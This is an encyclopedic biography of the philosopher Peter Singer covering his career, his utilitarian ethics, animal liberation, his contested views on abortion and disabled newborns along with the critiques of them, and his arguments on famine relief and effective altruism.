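# Peter Singer: his career, his ethics, effective altruism and his work on artificial intelligence

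## Education, university posts and honours

Peter Singer, born in Melbourne in 1946, is an Australian moral philosopher who works mainly in applied ethics, which deals with practical questions such as what to eat or how much money to give away. He is a utilitarian, meaning he believes the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone affected, counted impartially.

Singer is one of the few academic philosophers with many readers outside universities. He found them with two early works: the 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", on what people with money to spare owe to strangers, and the 1975 book *Animal Liberation*. In its profile *Peter A.D. Singer*, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences credits the book with helping to trigger the modern animal rights movement and the essay with inspiring effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find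 how given resources can do the most good. Singer has written or edited more than 50 books, some with others, and his work has appeared in more than 30 languages, according to the Berggruen Institute's short biography, *Peter Singer*. The institute awarded him its prize in 2021.

Singer has also sought general readers, and has written a regular column for the syndication service Project Syndicate since 2001. In Princeton University's *Q&A with Singer*, he said that much public debate about ethics is poor because people think ethics is a matter of taste, and so think they "might as well just abuse" their opponents. He wanted to show that reasoned discussion was possible. He attributed his plain style to his training in Melbourne and Oxford, where nobody got credit for a deep thought that might lie behind an unclear remark.

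### Melbourne and Oxford

Singer's parents were Jews who left Vienna after Nazi Germany annexed Austria in 1938. He later wrote a biography of his maternal grandfather, David Oppenheim, who died in the Theresienstadt concentration camp. Singer studied law, history and philosophy at the University of Melbourne, where he completed a bachelor's degree in 1967 and a master's in 1969. His master's thesis was called *Why Should I Be Moral?* He returned to that question in the second edition of his textbook *Practical Ethics* (1993), conceding that no answer gives everyone an overwhelming reason to act morally. He offered the more modest argument that people who pursue only their own happiness tend not to find it, and that most people need to feel part of something larger than their own concerns.

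He went to Oxford on a scholarship and earned the BPhil, a graduate degree in philosophy, in 1971. As a student in Melbourne he had led a university campaign against conscription for the Vietnam War. In his Oxford thesis he took up a related problem, whether people in a democracy have stronger reasons to obey the law than people elsewhere. The thesis became his first book, *Democracy and Disobedience* (1973).

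A lunch at Balliol College influenced Singer's later work more than anything else at Oxford. Richard Keshen, a fellow graduate student, took the salad after learning that the spaghetti sauce contained meat. Singer ate the spaghetti and eventually asked Keshen why he had avoided the meat. Keshen gave ethical reasons, and Singer has called the conversation probably the formative experience of his life. He could find only one book on the subject, Ruth Harrison's *Animal Machines*. He and his wife, Renata, gave up meat soon afterwards (a week or two later in one of his accounts, two months in another).

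### What Singer took from R. M. Hare

Singer says his most important mentors were H. J. McCloskey, who taught him in Melbourne; J. L. H. Thomas, who taught him to read Hegel; and R. M. Hare, who supervised his Oxford thesis. Hare's influence on Singer's ethics is the easiest to trace.

Hare held that moral judgements must be universalisable. Anyone who judges that a person ought to do something, or may do it, must judge the same of every case with the same general features, whoever is in each role. For example, if a man judges that he may play loud music at two in the morning, he must accept that a neighbour may do the same on a night when he himself is desperate to sleep. To judge honestly, he has to imagine being in the neighbour's position and having the neighbour's wishes instead of his own. Hare thought that anyone who did this for all the people affected would weigh everyone's preferences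 by their strength and choose the act that best satisfied them overall.

*Practical Ethics*, first published in 1979, rests on a shorter version of this argument. People who think ethically cannot give their own interests more weight just because those interests are theirs. They must give equal weight to the interests of everyone affected, so the right course is the one most likely to maximise those interests.

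The last step is the weak one. "Never break a promise" is also a universal rule, and someone can hold it consistently, in every role, without being a utilitarian. Universalisability rules out special pleading, but it does not by itself show that only consequences matter. Singer replies that people arrive at utilitarianism by extending to others the concern they already have for themselves, and that anyone who wants to add rights or absolute rules owes a further reason for them. This reply shifts the burden of proof but falls well short of proving utilitarianism.

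Singer also had to decide whose interests to count. In the tradition of Immanuel Kant, universalising applies to the judgements of rational agents, which Singer considers unjust to animals. He applies it instead to interests, whoever has them. He holds that sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure or pain, is the condition for having interests, so a mouse has them but a stone does not.

Hare's approach leads to preference utilitarianism, which judges consequences by how far they satisfy preferences, whereas hedonistic utilitarianism judges them by pleasure and suffering. The two theories can give different answers about a dying patient who would rather hear a painful truth than a comforting lie. The patient's wish for the truth matters in its own right under preference utilitarianism, but under hedonistic utilitarianism only how the patient and others will feel matters. Singer held the preference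 view for most of his career and has publicly supported the hedonistic one since 2014.

### Monash and the Centre for Human Bioethics

Singer was Radcliffe lecturer at University College, Oxford, from 1971 to 1973. He then spent 16 months as a visiting professor at New York University, where he influenced the views of the philosophers James Rachels and Peter Unger on animals and famine. After a short period at La Trobe University in Melbourne, he moved to the city's Monash University in 1977. He stayed there for more than two decades and chaired the philosophy department twice.

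In October 1980 Singer and the philosopher Helga Kuhse founded Monash's Centre for Human Bioethics, the first in Australia and one of the first in the world. Bioethics is the study of the moral questions raised by medicine and the life sciences. The centre worked on these questions as new techniques reached hospitals. In Melbourne the pressing issue was in-vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. Australia's first IVF baby had been born in the city that June. Singer edited a guide to the moral issues, *Test-Tube Babies* (1982), with William Walters, and wrote *The Reproduction Revolution* (1984) with Deane Wells. Singer and Wells proposed that non-profit State Surrogacy Boards oversee surrogate motherhood, rather than banning it or leaving it to the market. The boards would ensure that the arrangement was fair to both sides and that the surrogate received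 a fee on top of her medical expenses.

The centre's other well-known subject was the treatment of severely disabled newborns. In *Should the Baby Live?* (1985), Kuhse and Singer argued that ending such an infant's life can sometimes be right. This has drawn more protest than any of Singer's other positions.

The two founders also started the journal *Bioethics*. In 1989 the centre began offering one of the world's first master's degrees in bioethics, and its staff have advised governments and law reform agencies. The centre is now called the Monash Bioethics Centre.

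Singer joined the Labor Party in 1974, left because he was disappointed with Bob Hawke's centrist leadership, and in 1992 became a founding member of the Greens in the state of Victoria. He ran for the Greens twice, winning 28% of the vote in a 1994 by-election for the federal seat of Kooyong and 3% in the 1996 Senate election.

### Princeton, Melbourne and Singapore

In 1999 Singer became Ira W. DeCamp Professor of Bioethics at Princeton's University Center for Human Values. Disability rights activists and others protested against the appointment. From 2005 he divided his time between Princeton and the University of Melbourne, where he was Laureate Professor.

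His undergraduate course at Princeton had the same title as his book *Practical Ethics*, and its description was mostly questions, such as whether a human embryo has a greater claim to protection than a chimpanzee. He told the university that he did not want students to treat professors as authorities and write down what they say. The reading list included *Peter Singer Under Fire*, a collection of essays attacking his views, with his replies. He found that students argued hardest about eating animals and about global poverty.

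Singer kept his Princeton chair into 2024, although some accounts date his retirement to 2023, the year of his last lecture there. *Peter Singer Princeton Farewell Conference*, the university's announcement of a public meeting on 13 and 14 May 2024, still describes him as holding the chair, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences gives his tenure as 25 years, which also points to 2024. He is now emeritus. When he signed the *Statement in support of Nathan Cofnas* (2026), an open letter on academic freedom, he also listed a visiting post at the National University of Singapore.

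### Honours

Australia made Singer a Companion of the Order of Australia in 2012 "for eminent service to philosophy and bioethics", citing his part in public debate on global poverty and animal welfare. In 2021 he won the $1 million Berggruen Prize for Philosophy and Culture. The jury praised his "widely influential and intellectually rigorous work in reinvigorating utilitarianism", within universities and as a force for change outside them.

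He gave away the prize money, half of it to The Life You Can Save, the anti-poverty charity he had founded. He defended this choice by saying that each dollar the organisation spent over the previous three years had raised an average of $17 for the charities it recommends. If extra spending worked as well as past spending, $500,000 would raise about $8.5 million. He planned to give more than a third of the prize to groups working against intensive animal farming.

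Singer shared the BBVA Foundation Frontiers of Knowledge Award in Humanities and Social Sciences with the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker. Princeton University dates the award to 2023, while some lists give 2022, the year in the name of the award's edition.

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected Singer in 2025. In June of that year, Vrije Universiteit Brussel gave him an honorary doctorate. The university described him as an animal rights pioneer who had spent half a century seeking remedies for poverty, disease and other suffering, even when that meant taking controversial positions.

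### Public work since retirement

Retirement has not slowed his output much. He has published a short book on turkey farming and co-written another on the welfare of wild-caught shrimp. A chatbot built on his writings answers ethical questions in his name. He and the Polish philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek have made a podcast, *Lives Well Lived*.

He also has a newsletter, *Bold Reasoning with Peter Singer*, which often responds to the news. In October 2026 the US Department of War said on social media that its focus was "Americanism, not effective altruism". The newsletter published a reply, *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026), which lists Suzi Jamil as its author but is written in the first person as Singer. He answered that the remark revealed more about the department than about the movement.

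In 2018 Singer, the Italian philosopher Francesca Minerva and the Oxford philosopher Jeff McMahan founded the *Journal of Controversial Ideas*, which he has co-edited since 2021. The journal is free to read and peer-reviewed, and authors can publish under a pseudonym if they fear for their jobs or safety. *'Journal of Controversial Ideas' with Prof. Peter Singer*, a podcast episode from the American free-speech group FIRE, includes the editors' description of it as the first interdisciplinary journal created specifically to promote free inquiry on controversial topics. In Big Think's video interview *What if the truth offends?*, Singer argued that silencing uncomfortable ideas makes nobody safer and leaves people less able to reason about the problems they face.

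The case of Nathan Cofnas, an American philosopher who argues that racial groups differ in intelligence and that the differences have a genetic basis, has tested that position. In 2024, when Cofnas was a research fellow at Cambridge, one of his blog posts on the subject caused an outcry, and Singer wrote a column defending his right to publish the post. In the column, carried by The Japan Times (2024), Singer observed that nobody at Cambridge seemed to have minded an earlier post in which Cofnas argued that people on the political right are on average less intelligent than people on the left. Emmanuel College, Cambridge, ended its affiliation with Cofnas that year.

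Ghent University in Belgium then hired him for a temporary research post. On 11 March 2026, 48 members of the department, more than 70% of its active staff, wrote to the rector, Petra De Sutter, asking how his statements could be compatible with the university's code of ethics. A separate open letter called his work racist pseudoscience and urged the university to act. Singer, Minerva and McMahan organised a reply, which had more than 120 signatures within days. Daily Nous' *Faculty & Students at Ghent Call for Resignation of “Race Science” Philosopher* (2026) describes both protests and prints the reply.

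The signatories of that reply did not endorse "any specific claims Cofnas has made". They held that academics must be able to make controversial claims "without fear of losing their employment", that others should be free to criticise those claims, and that Cofnas's opponents had not tried to engage with his empirical claims. They accepted that a university may close down debate as a last resort, to prevent "a clear threat of lasting substantial harm". This exception is a test of consequences, as one would expect from a utilitarian. But the opponents' main charge was that Cofnas was not doing legitimate research. If they are right, the case depends on academic competence as well as freedom of opinion, and the letter gives little guidance on how a university should judge competence.

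In his newsletter in June, Singer added that trying to prevent research on the topic may not be the best course of action.

Ghent has not dismissed Cofnas, but it suspended him on 20 August 2026 over a different matter: his public remarks about Jason Arday, a Cambridge professor whom he had accused of plagiarism and who had since died by suicide. De Sutter said that she supported academic freedom "100%" and that critics of the procedure did not know the file, according to The Brussels Times' *Ghent University denies restricting academic freedom in suspending 'race realist' Cofnas* (2026). Six days after the suspension, the university replaced it with narrower restrictions: Cofnas must work from home, may not teach, and may research only the subjects Ghent hired him for. In late November, the university extended these restrictions until the end of February 2027 while its preliminary investigation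 continues, according to The Brussels Times' *Ghent University extends disciplinary measures against philosopher* (2026).

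## Equal consideration of interests: animals, killing and disability

Singer's case for equality does not depend on people having equal abilities. In the third edition of *Practical Ethics* (2011), he supposes, purely for the sake of argument, that genes explain part of the gap in average IQ scores between racial groups. He argues that even this would not justify racism, because intelligence makes no difference to people's most important interests, such as avoiding pain, having enough to eat and being free to pursue their own projects. He quotes Thomas Jefferson, who wrote that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him "lord of the property or person of others".

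Singer bases equality on the principle of equal consideration of interests, which says that anyone deciding what to do should give equal weight to the similar interests of everyone affected. A being's abilities can change which interests it has, but not how much a given interest counts.

Equal consideration can require unequal treatment. Singer imagines having only two shots of morphine and coming across two earthquake victims, one in agony with a crushed leg and the other in slight pain from a gashed thigh. Equal treatment would mean one shot each. But a second shot would do more for the person with the crushed leg than a first shot would do for the other, so she should get both.

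In that case, unequal treatment leaves the victims closer to equality, but it can also widen the gap between people. Suppose one victim has lost a leg and may lose a toe from her remaining foot, while another may lose a leg, and there are enough supplies to treat only one of them. Singer would save the leg, even though this helps the person who is already better off. For this reason he calls equal consideration a "minimal principle of equality".

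### The argument of *Animal Liberation*

Singer applied the principle to animals in an essay, *All Animals Are Equal* (1974), and at book length in *Animal Liberation* (1975). The argument has four premises:

1. Suffering matters equally whoever feels it, so far as anyone can compare one being's suffering with another's.
2. Many animals can suffer.
3. A being's species is not in itself a reason to discount its suffering.
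4. Factory farming and most animal experiments cause great suffering for the sake of much smaller benefits to people.

It follows that factory farming and most animal experiments are wrong.

People who reject the third premise are guilty of what Singer calls speciesism, which means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word to sound like "racism" and "sexism", and Singer made it widely known.

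The comparison between animal liberation and other liberation movements began as satire. After Mary Wollstonecraft published her defence of women's rights in 1792, the philosopher Thomas Taylor mocked it in *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes*. He suggested that her reasoning would apply to dogs, cats and horses too, which he considered absurd. Singer replies that the basic principle does extend to animals and that this is not absurd. Equal consideration does not give every being the same rights. It makes no sense to talk about a pig's right to vote, because a pig cannot vote, but the principle covers its interest in not suffering.

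The fourth premise is partly factual. Singer argued that people in industrial societies eat meat for its taste, since plants can supply protein far more efficiently. He cited an estimate that cattle eat 21 pounds of protein for every pound they yield as beef or veal. To keep meat cheap, farmers confine animals in cramped conditions for their whole lives. Singer concluded that people sacrifice the animals' most important interests to a trivial interest of their own.

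Singer defends the third premise with what philosophers call the argument from marginal cases. Infants and some people with severe brain damage have less ability to reason or use language than many adult animals. People who think that humans count for more usually point to abilities like these, so they must either deny these humans that higher status or rely on species after all.

Singer asks whether an experimenter would use an orphaned human infant if that were the only way to save many lives. (He specifies an orphan to keep the parents' feelings out of the question.) He argues that an experimenter who refuses, but would use an adult ape or cat, is discriminating by species, because the animal is more aware of what is happening to it and, as far as anyone can tell, at least as sensitive to pain. Singer rejects the objection that the infant will grow into a reasoning adult. He replies that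 a fetus has the same potential, so the objector would have to oppose abortion as well. The objection also does not cover humans with irreversible brain damage.

By itself, this comparison only shows an inconsistency, which people could also remove by treating those humans worse. Singer rules that out with his first premise, under which the infant's pain counts in full, so the cat's must too.

Singer's argument does not rely on animal rights, unlike that of the American philosopher Tom Regan. Regan's *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) argues that an animal with beliefs, desires and a life that can go well or badly for it has inherent value, so nobody may use it merely as a means, whatever the benefit to others. Regan wanted to abolish animal experiments. Singer weighs interests, so he cannot rule out every experiment in advance, and his theory protects animals less than Regan's when the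 benefits of harming them are large. In a 2006 BBC documentary, the Oxford neurosurgeon Tipu Aziz told Singer that research on about 100 monkeys had helped some 40,000 patients, and Singer accepted that such work could be justified.

### Whether species matters in itself

The English conservative philosopher Roger Scruton complained in 2000 that Singer relied on "a vacuous utilitarianism" and overlooked "the real distinction between persons and animals". Scruton saw morality as a relationship between beings who can hold one another responsible. In his view, only such beings have rights, although they also have duties of care towards animals. He still included infants and severely disabled people in the moral community because members of their kind normally become responsible adults.

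Scruton's complaint about persons is unfair, since Singer's account of killing depends on that distinction. Scruton's point about kinds is more serious, because it offers a way around the argument from marginal cases. Singer replies to such arguments that people should judge individuals by their own characteristics and not by what is normal for their group, just as they shouldn't use a racial group's average IQ to decide how to treat one of its members. This is convincing about pain, at least, because what is normal for a species doesn't affect how much an injury hurts.

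Bernard Williams, a leading British moral philosopher, took another approach in his posthumous essay "The Human Prejudice", which *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) explains and defends. Williams held that nothing, including humans, matters from a cosmic point of view. People who favour humans therefore need only claim that humans matter more to one another. On his view, the properties Singer prefers, such as sentience, have no cosmic importance either. If they count because people care about them, being human can count for the same reason.

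Williams then imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without human beings. He thought people could resist out of loyalty to their species, much as a group might defend its ethnic or cultural identity. He doubted that anyone who rejected such loyalty could justify resisting.

In a 2009 reply, Singer accepted the consequence. He thought it far-fetched that a fair-minded and well-informed judge would ever conclude that removing humanity was the only option. But if it really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he said, people should reject their "tribal" instinct and side with what is right.

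Williams and Singer also disagreed about the ideal observer, an imaginary being who takes in everyone's experiences impartially. Williams thought that such a being would find the world's suffering unbearable and want to destroy the planet. Singer objected that the observer would take in the world's pleasures too. Grau answers that nobody who felt all that suffering could stay sane, however much pleasure came with it. He may be right, but equal consideration requires people only to compare like interests fairly, as they already do among humans, and not to feel everything at once.

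Williams is more persuasive when he says that concern for sentience needs a starting point just as much as concern for humanity does. Singer cannot prove his starting point to someone who does not share it. Yet loyalty to a family or nation does not normally entitle people to inflict great harm on outsiders for a small gain, and loyalty to a species would need similar limits. Grau himself finds the moral arguments against factory farming "utterly convincing". A moderate preference for humans would contradict Singer's principle but leave much of his practical case intact.

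The American philosopher Shelly Kagan makes the narrower objection that people can favour their own species without being prejudiced. *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* defends the same conclusion with a different argument, because many philosophers found Kagan's unsatisfactory. If either argument succeeds, Singer can no longer simply rely on the parallel with racism and has to argue directly that species is irrelevant.

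### Killing and the concept of a person

In *Practical Ethics*, Singer treats killing as a separate question from causing pain. He holds that pain is equally bad for any being that feels it, but death is worse for some beings than for others. It is worst for a person, by which he means a rational, self-aware being that can want to go on living. By this definition, some animals, such as chimpanzees, may be persons, and newborn babies are not.

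Singer's explanation draws on preference utilitarianism, his theory at the time. Killing a person thwarts their wish to go on living and every plan that depends on their being alive. In *Taking Life* (2011), a chapter from the book's third edition, he contrasts persons with beings that are conscious but have no idea of themselves as existing over time. He calls these beings replaceable because painlessly killing such an animal in its sleep and replacing it with an equally happy one would thwart no wish about the future.

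Defenders of meat-eating have long used a similar argument. The Victorian essayist Leslie Stephen wrote that the pig "has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon", since without that demand there would be no pigs. Singer replies that this cannot excuse factory farming, where the animals' lives seem to be more of a burden than a benefit to them. He adds that it would also permit people to breed human clones with the minds of infants, keep them happy and then kill them for their organs.

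It is also unclear how many animals are replaceable. One response published with the chapter gives the example of a cow crossing a field to reach greener grass. She can satisfy her desire for the grass only by staying alive for a while, even if she has no concept of life or death.

The idea of a person shapes Singer's view of abortion. Opponents of abortion often argue that no morally important line separates a fetus from a newborn baby. Singer agrees, but concludes that neither is a person. He holds that a fetus that cannot yet feel anything has no interests to weigh against the woman's. A later fetus may be able to feel pain, which counts, but the woman's serious interests normally outweigh its own.

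Singer distinguishes three kinds of euthanasia. It is voluntary when the patient asks to die, involuntary when the patient could consent but has not, and non-voluntary when the patient, such as a newborn, cannot understand the choice. He supports voluntary euthanasia because it respects a person's wishes about living, and he opposes involuntary euthanasia in practice for the same reason.

Singer told Big Think that his interest in newborns came from doctors in neonatal intensive care, who consulted his bioethics centre about babies with conditions such as severe spina bifida. The doctors did not think it was a good thing for these babies to survive. Singer came to believe that parents in such cases should be able to end the child's life swiftly.

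In the second edition of *Practical Ethics* (1993), Singer writes that parents and their doctor may make sure that an infant dies quickly and without suffering, provided they agree that the child's life would be so miserable, or so lacking in even minimal satisfactions, that prolonging it would be inhumane or futile. His examples include anencephaly, in which most of the brain is missing and the child will never be conscious, and the chromosomal disorder trisomy 18. He holds that the state should never make this decision for the parents.

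Singer also goes beyond these cases, where his position is much harder to defend. He accepts in the book that most people with haemophilia, a disorder that prevents blood from clotting normally, find life well worth living. But on the "total" version of utilitarianism, which counts the happiness of people who do not yet exist, killing a newborn with haemophilia could be right if the parents would then have a healthier child and nobody else suffered. The justification would fail if another couple adopted the baby, because the parents could then have a second child without the first one dying.

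Ever since the book appeared, Singer has been associated with its statement that "killing a disabled infant is not morally equivalent to killing a person". An earlier version used "defective" instead of "disabled". In answers he wrote for Princeton, reposted by Progress Pond, Singer called the quotation accurate but misleading to readers who do not know what he means by "person".

Singer has changed some details of his view. According to Humanitas, a hostile source, he once suggested a period of 28 days after birth in which parents could decide, but later preferred to judge case by case. *Bioethics Professor Peter Singer Renews His Fight For Animal Rights* (Klein, 2023) reports that he has also advised parents to talk to people with similar disabilities and to the parents of disabled children.

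### Protests and the disability critique

Opposition to Singer first became intense in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, where the Nazi murder of disabled people had made euthanasia very difficult to discuss. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, organisers cancelled his lectures and protesters disrupted university courses that used *Practical Ethics*. At a lecture in Zurich in 1991, a man jumped onto the stage, pulled off Singer's glasses and stamped on them.

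In 1999 protesters at Princeton blocked the entrance to the main administrative building and demanded that the university withdraw Singer's appointment. Police arrested 14 members of Not Dead Yet, an American disability rights group that opposes assisted suicide. Steve Forbes, a Princeton trustee who was seeking the Republican nomination for president, said he would give the university no more money while Singer was there. Singer and the university's president both received death threats, but the university stood by the appointment.

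Harriet McBryde Johnson, a disability rights lawyer from South Carolina, had sent money to help those arrested. She had a muscle-wasting disease and used a powered wheelchair. After she challenged Singer at a lecture in 2001, they argued by email for weeks and he invited her to address his students at Princeton. Johnson (2003) described the visit in *Unspeakable Conversations*, written for The New York Times Magazine.

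Her main argument was that a disability does not predict how good a life will be. People born disabled grow up with their condition and build their lives around it, and those who become disabled later adapt. She also rejected the idea of replacing one baby with another. She said that she and her non-disabled brother had such different gifts and flaws that nobody could measure them on one scale.

Johnson also attacked the idea that parents' preferences could justify killing. She said that adopters often pass over mixed-race babies too, and argued that a law allowing parents to kill those babies would endorse racial prejudice. Singer agreed that this would be horrible, but he thought it reasonable to prefer a child without a disability, on the grounds that disability makes a person "worse off". When he asked her to imagine a disabled child watching others play on a beach, she described enjoying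 the beach as a girl.

In *Taking Life*, Singer supports part of his answer with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A pregnant woman can take a harmless pill that will prevent her child from having a significant disability. Almost everyone thinks she should take it, which is hard to explain unless the disability would make the child's life go less well. But this does not show how much worse the life would be, let alone that it would not be worth living.

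Johnson also cited research suggesting that the public, and doctors in particular, rate disabled people's quality of life lower than disabled people do. Under Singer's proposal, parents and doctors would make the decision, but parents may know little about the condition and doctors tend to underestimate the quality of such lives. His later advice to consult disabled people addresses this problem but does not remove it. The objection is very strong for haemophilia but has little force for anencephaly, since there is no experience to misjudge.

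His answers to other charges are better. His proposal leaves the choice to parents, which separates it from a state programme to eliminate disabled people. His account of persons also explains why he sees no threat to disabled adults who want to live. Neither answer satisfied the National Council on Disability, which advises the US government. Its *NCD Response to Controversial Peter Singer Interview* (2015) condemned as "shocking" remarks in which he had linked the subject to healthcare rationing.

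Johnson came to like Singer, to the dismay of some fellow activists, but thought he had taken a common prejudice to its logical conclusion. After she died in 2008, Singer wrote that she had always presented his views "with scrupulous fairness" and that he missed her criticism.

### From preferences to pleasure

In a 1980 review of *Practical Ethics*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart identified a weakness in Singer's account of why killing persons is worse than killing other beings. Preference utilitarians aim to satisfy preferences as much as possible overall. Hart asked why a new person's satisfied preferences could not make up for someone else's thwarted wish to go on living. If they could, persons would be replaceable too.

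Singer answered that an unsatisfied preference is like a debt, and satisfying it only cancels the debt. Nobody makes themselves thirsty because there is plenty of water to drink. Creating a new person with new preferences therefore does not compensate for killing an existing one. But everyone dies with some wishes unsatisfied, so on this view every life ends with a debt, and it would have been better if nobody had ever been born. Singer could not accept this, because he thought a universe of people leading rich and happy lives was obviously better than one with no conscious beings. That judgment required a kind of value that does not depend on anyone's existing preferences.

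By 2011 he was no longer confident that preference utilitarianism alone could solve these problems. Reading a draft of Parfit's *On What Matters* had also made him more open to the idea that there are objective moral truths, independent of what anyone wants. In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), he and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek defended objective moral truth and hedonistic utilitarianism, drawing on the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick.

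Sceptics often argue that if natural selection shaped people's moral intuitions, those intuitions may be good for survival without being true. Singer and de Lazari-Radek accept this for many intuitions. Evolution readily explains why people favour themselves, their children and their own group, so the strength of these feelings is poor evidence that they are justified. The judgement that a stranger's good matters as much as one's own is much harder to explain by evolution, because acting on it would usually have left people with fewer descendants. Singer and de Lazari-Radek conclude that this judgement comes from reason and that the evolutionary challenge does not undermine it.

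Critics can reply that impartial concern may be an extension of sympathies that evolved in small groups. Even if the argument for impartiality works, it doesn't show what people should impartially promote. The case for hedonism needs further arguments, including the claim that people know from direct experience that pain is bad.

After Singer's change of theory, the wish to go on living no longer counts in its own right. Death is bad because it removes future happiness and causes grief and fear among the living. A person may lose more happiness than a mouse does, but the difference is now one of degree. On the total view, even persons are replaceable in principle. Killing them is still especially bad, but largely for the indirect reason that persons can understand that others might kill them, and would live in fear if society allowed it. This reason is weaker when a killing would remain secret.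 Singer has not withdrawn his practical conclusions about abortion, euthanasia or newborns, but he has given up his earlier explanation of why killing persons is especially wrong.

### *Animal Liberation Now*

The case against factory farming needs no such repair, since both theories count suffering. In *Animal Liberation Now* (2023), about two-thirds of which is new text, Singer mostly updates the facts. He gives more attention to farmed fish and includes octopuses, lobsters and crabs among the animals that can feel pain. He also discusses how animal farming contributes to climate change and the risk that factory farms will start pandemics.

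He visited farms for the original book, but this time he relied mainly on farming journals and other industry sources. In one of his examples, from 2020, American producers locked a million pigs in sheds and added heat and humidity until the animals died of heatstroke.

Singer thinks the treatment of animals has improved, but unevenly. He told Klein that there was hardly an animal movement before 1975. The European Union, the United Kingdom and some US states have since introduced reforms, but he called the changes to farming across the United States as a whole "pretty minimal". Experiments on animals also continue, and he considers many of them cruel and pointless.

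## The duty to help strangers and the effective altruism movement

Singer applied equal consideration of interests to distant strangers before he applied it to animals. By November 1971, civil war, a cyclone and long-standing poverty had turned at least nine million people from East Bengal, now Bangladesh, into destitute refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and the world had given about £65 million. Britain had given £14.75 million, while its share of the cost of developing the supersonic airliner Concorde already exceeded £275 million.

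Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, argued that people in rich countries could not justify this response. In outline, the argument runs:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. People who can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance ought to do so.
3. People with money to spare can prevent some of this suffering by giving up things that matter far less.

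Singer argues that people ought to prevent something bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. To illustrate this premise, he imagines walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. He ought to wade in and pull the child out, because muddy clothes are trivial compared with a death. Singer concludes that affluent people ought to give money to help those who lack food, shelter or medical care.

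Most people regard giving to famine relief as charity, so they praise those who give but do not blame those who don't. Singer calls it a duty. He argues that buying new clothes to look well dressed is wrong if the old ones are warm enough and the money could stop someone from starving. To show that this view has not always seemed strange, he quotes Thomas Aquinas, who held that whatever people have in superabundance belongs by natural right to the poor.

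### Distance and other possible helpers

Singer denies that the duty to help the refugees was weaker because they were thousands of miles away or because millions of other people could have helped them. He argues that anyone who accepts that morality is impartial cannot discount people's suffering because they live far away. Distance can matter in practice, since it is easier to see what a neighbour needs, but he thought relief organisations had largely solved this problem by sending experts to direct the aid.

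Singer argues that the presence of other people who could help does not remove the duty, since a passer-by would still have to rescue the child if several people were standing around the pond doing nothing. He also considers a subtler objection, that if the refugees would have enough when everyone in similar circumstances gave £5, nobody has to give more than £5. He replies that this is true only if the others actually give, and most of them will not.

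One objection is that if everyone took Singer's advice and gave as much as they could, relief funds would receive more than they could use. Singer replies that people should take into account what others have given or are likely to give, so each person's duty decreases as donations come in.

Another difference between the pond and famine is harder to dismiss. The rescuer's task ends after one rescue, but a donor who has just saved one life can save another by giving again.

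### How much the duty demands

Singer's second premise, the strong version of his principle, requires people to keep giving until another gift would cause them or their dependants as much suffering as it would relieve. He accepts that this would leave donors almost as poor as the refugees.

He also offers a moderate version, under which people must prevent something very bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. This version allows a family to go on holiday if rest and time together have any moral significance. The strong version does not allow it if giving up the holiday would save a stranger's life, because the holiday matters less than the life.

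Singer believes the strong principle is correct. He included the moderate one to show that even a weaker assumption would change society, because people would have to stop spending so much on trivia.

The American philosopher John Arthur objected that the moderate principle might require very little, depending on what people consider significant. In a later postscript to the essay, Singer conceded that someone could value fashionable clothes without being obviously irrational, and that the moderate principle was therefore too weak. He still thought it would bind most people, who admit that they spend a lot of money on things they themselves consider unimportant.

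Many philosophers find the strong principle too demanding. Kwame Anthony Appiah, for instance, accepts that we have obligations to foreigners but denies that they are so large. Singer answers that most people are partly selfish, so their failure to do everything they ought to do isn't evidence that they needn't do it.

Henry Sidgwick and the Oxford philosopher J. O. Urmson had raised the more practical worry that people who are asked for too much may stop following moral rules altogether. Singer thought this unlikely. He argued that what people are willing to do depends heavily on what others around them do, and that giving away half of one's income sounds absurd only where 5% counts as generous. He added that the worry bears only on what to demand of others, not on what each person ought to do.

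These replies are consistent, but they will not persuade anyone who thinks, as Arthur did, that people may give extra weight to their own lives and projects. Singer can answer that view only by appealing to impartiality, the same premise he could not prove to Bernard Williams in the argument over animals.

### *The Life You Can Save*

In *The Singer Solution to World Poverty*, an essay first published in 1999, Singer still asked people to give away nearly all the money they didn't need for necessities. He wrote that an American household with an income of $50,000 spent about $30,000 on necessities and should give away most of the remaining $20,000 or so.

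His book *The Life You Can Save*, first published in 2009, asks for much less. The chapter "A Realistic Standard" follows one called "Asking Too Much?", and an appendix sets out a giving scale that, like income tax, has higher rates for higher incomes. In the version his organisation now uses in the United States, people earning less than $40,000 a year give whatever they can afford without hardship, and those earning between $40,000 and $80,000 give 1%. Giving What We Can's *How much money should we donate to charity* describes the effect on the donor's standard of living as "barely noticeable".

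*The Life You Can Save suggests people earning 40 to 80 k$/year*, a post by a member of the effective altruism movement, criticises the 1% rate as too low. The organisation replied that its job is to influence as many people as possible, not to set the most ambitious standard. This answer is consistent with Singer's 1972 distinction between what people should do and what to ask of them. A request for 1% that many people accept may raise more than a request for 40% that almost everyone refuses. But the scale is a fundraising policy, and someone who follows it has not done all that the strong principle requires.

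The organisation, also called The Life You Can Save, recommends charities that work against extreme poverty and encourages people to support them. In 2019 it released an updated edition of the book free online. According to its *2025 annual report*, supporters gave about $24.1 million to the recommended charities in 2025, up from $20.3 million in 2024, and the organisation spent $2.6 million on its own work. That is about $9 raised for every dollar spent, well below the $17 Singer quoted when he gave the organisation half of his Berggruen Prize money.

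Such totals depend on which gifts the organisation attributes to its own influence. It leaves out people who go on to donate through the charity evaluator GiveWell (The Life You Can Save, 2026), which makes the totals too low, but some of the donors it counts might have given anyway.

### What it costs to save a life

In the October 2026 newsletter post published under Jamil's name, Singer wrote that effective altruists had directed $1.4 billion to charities expected to save over 340,000 lives. That works out to about $4,100 per life.

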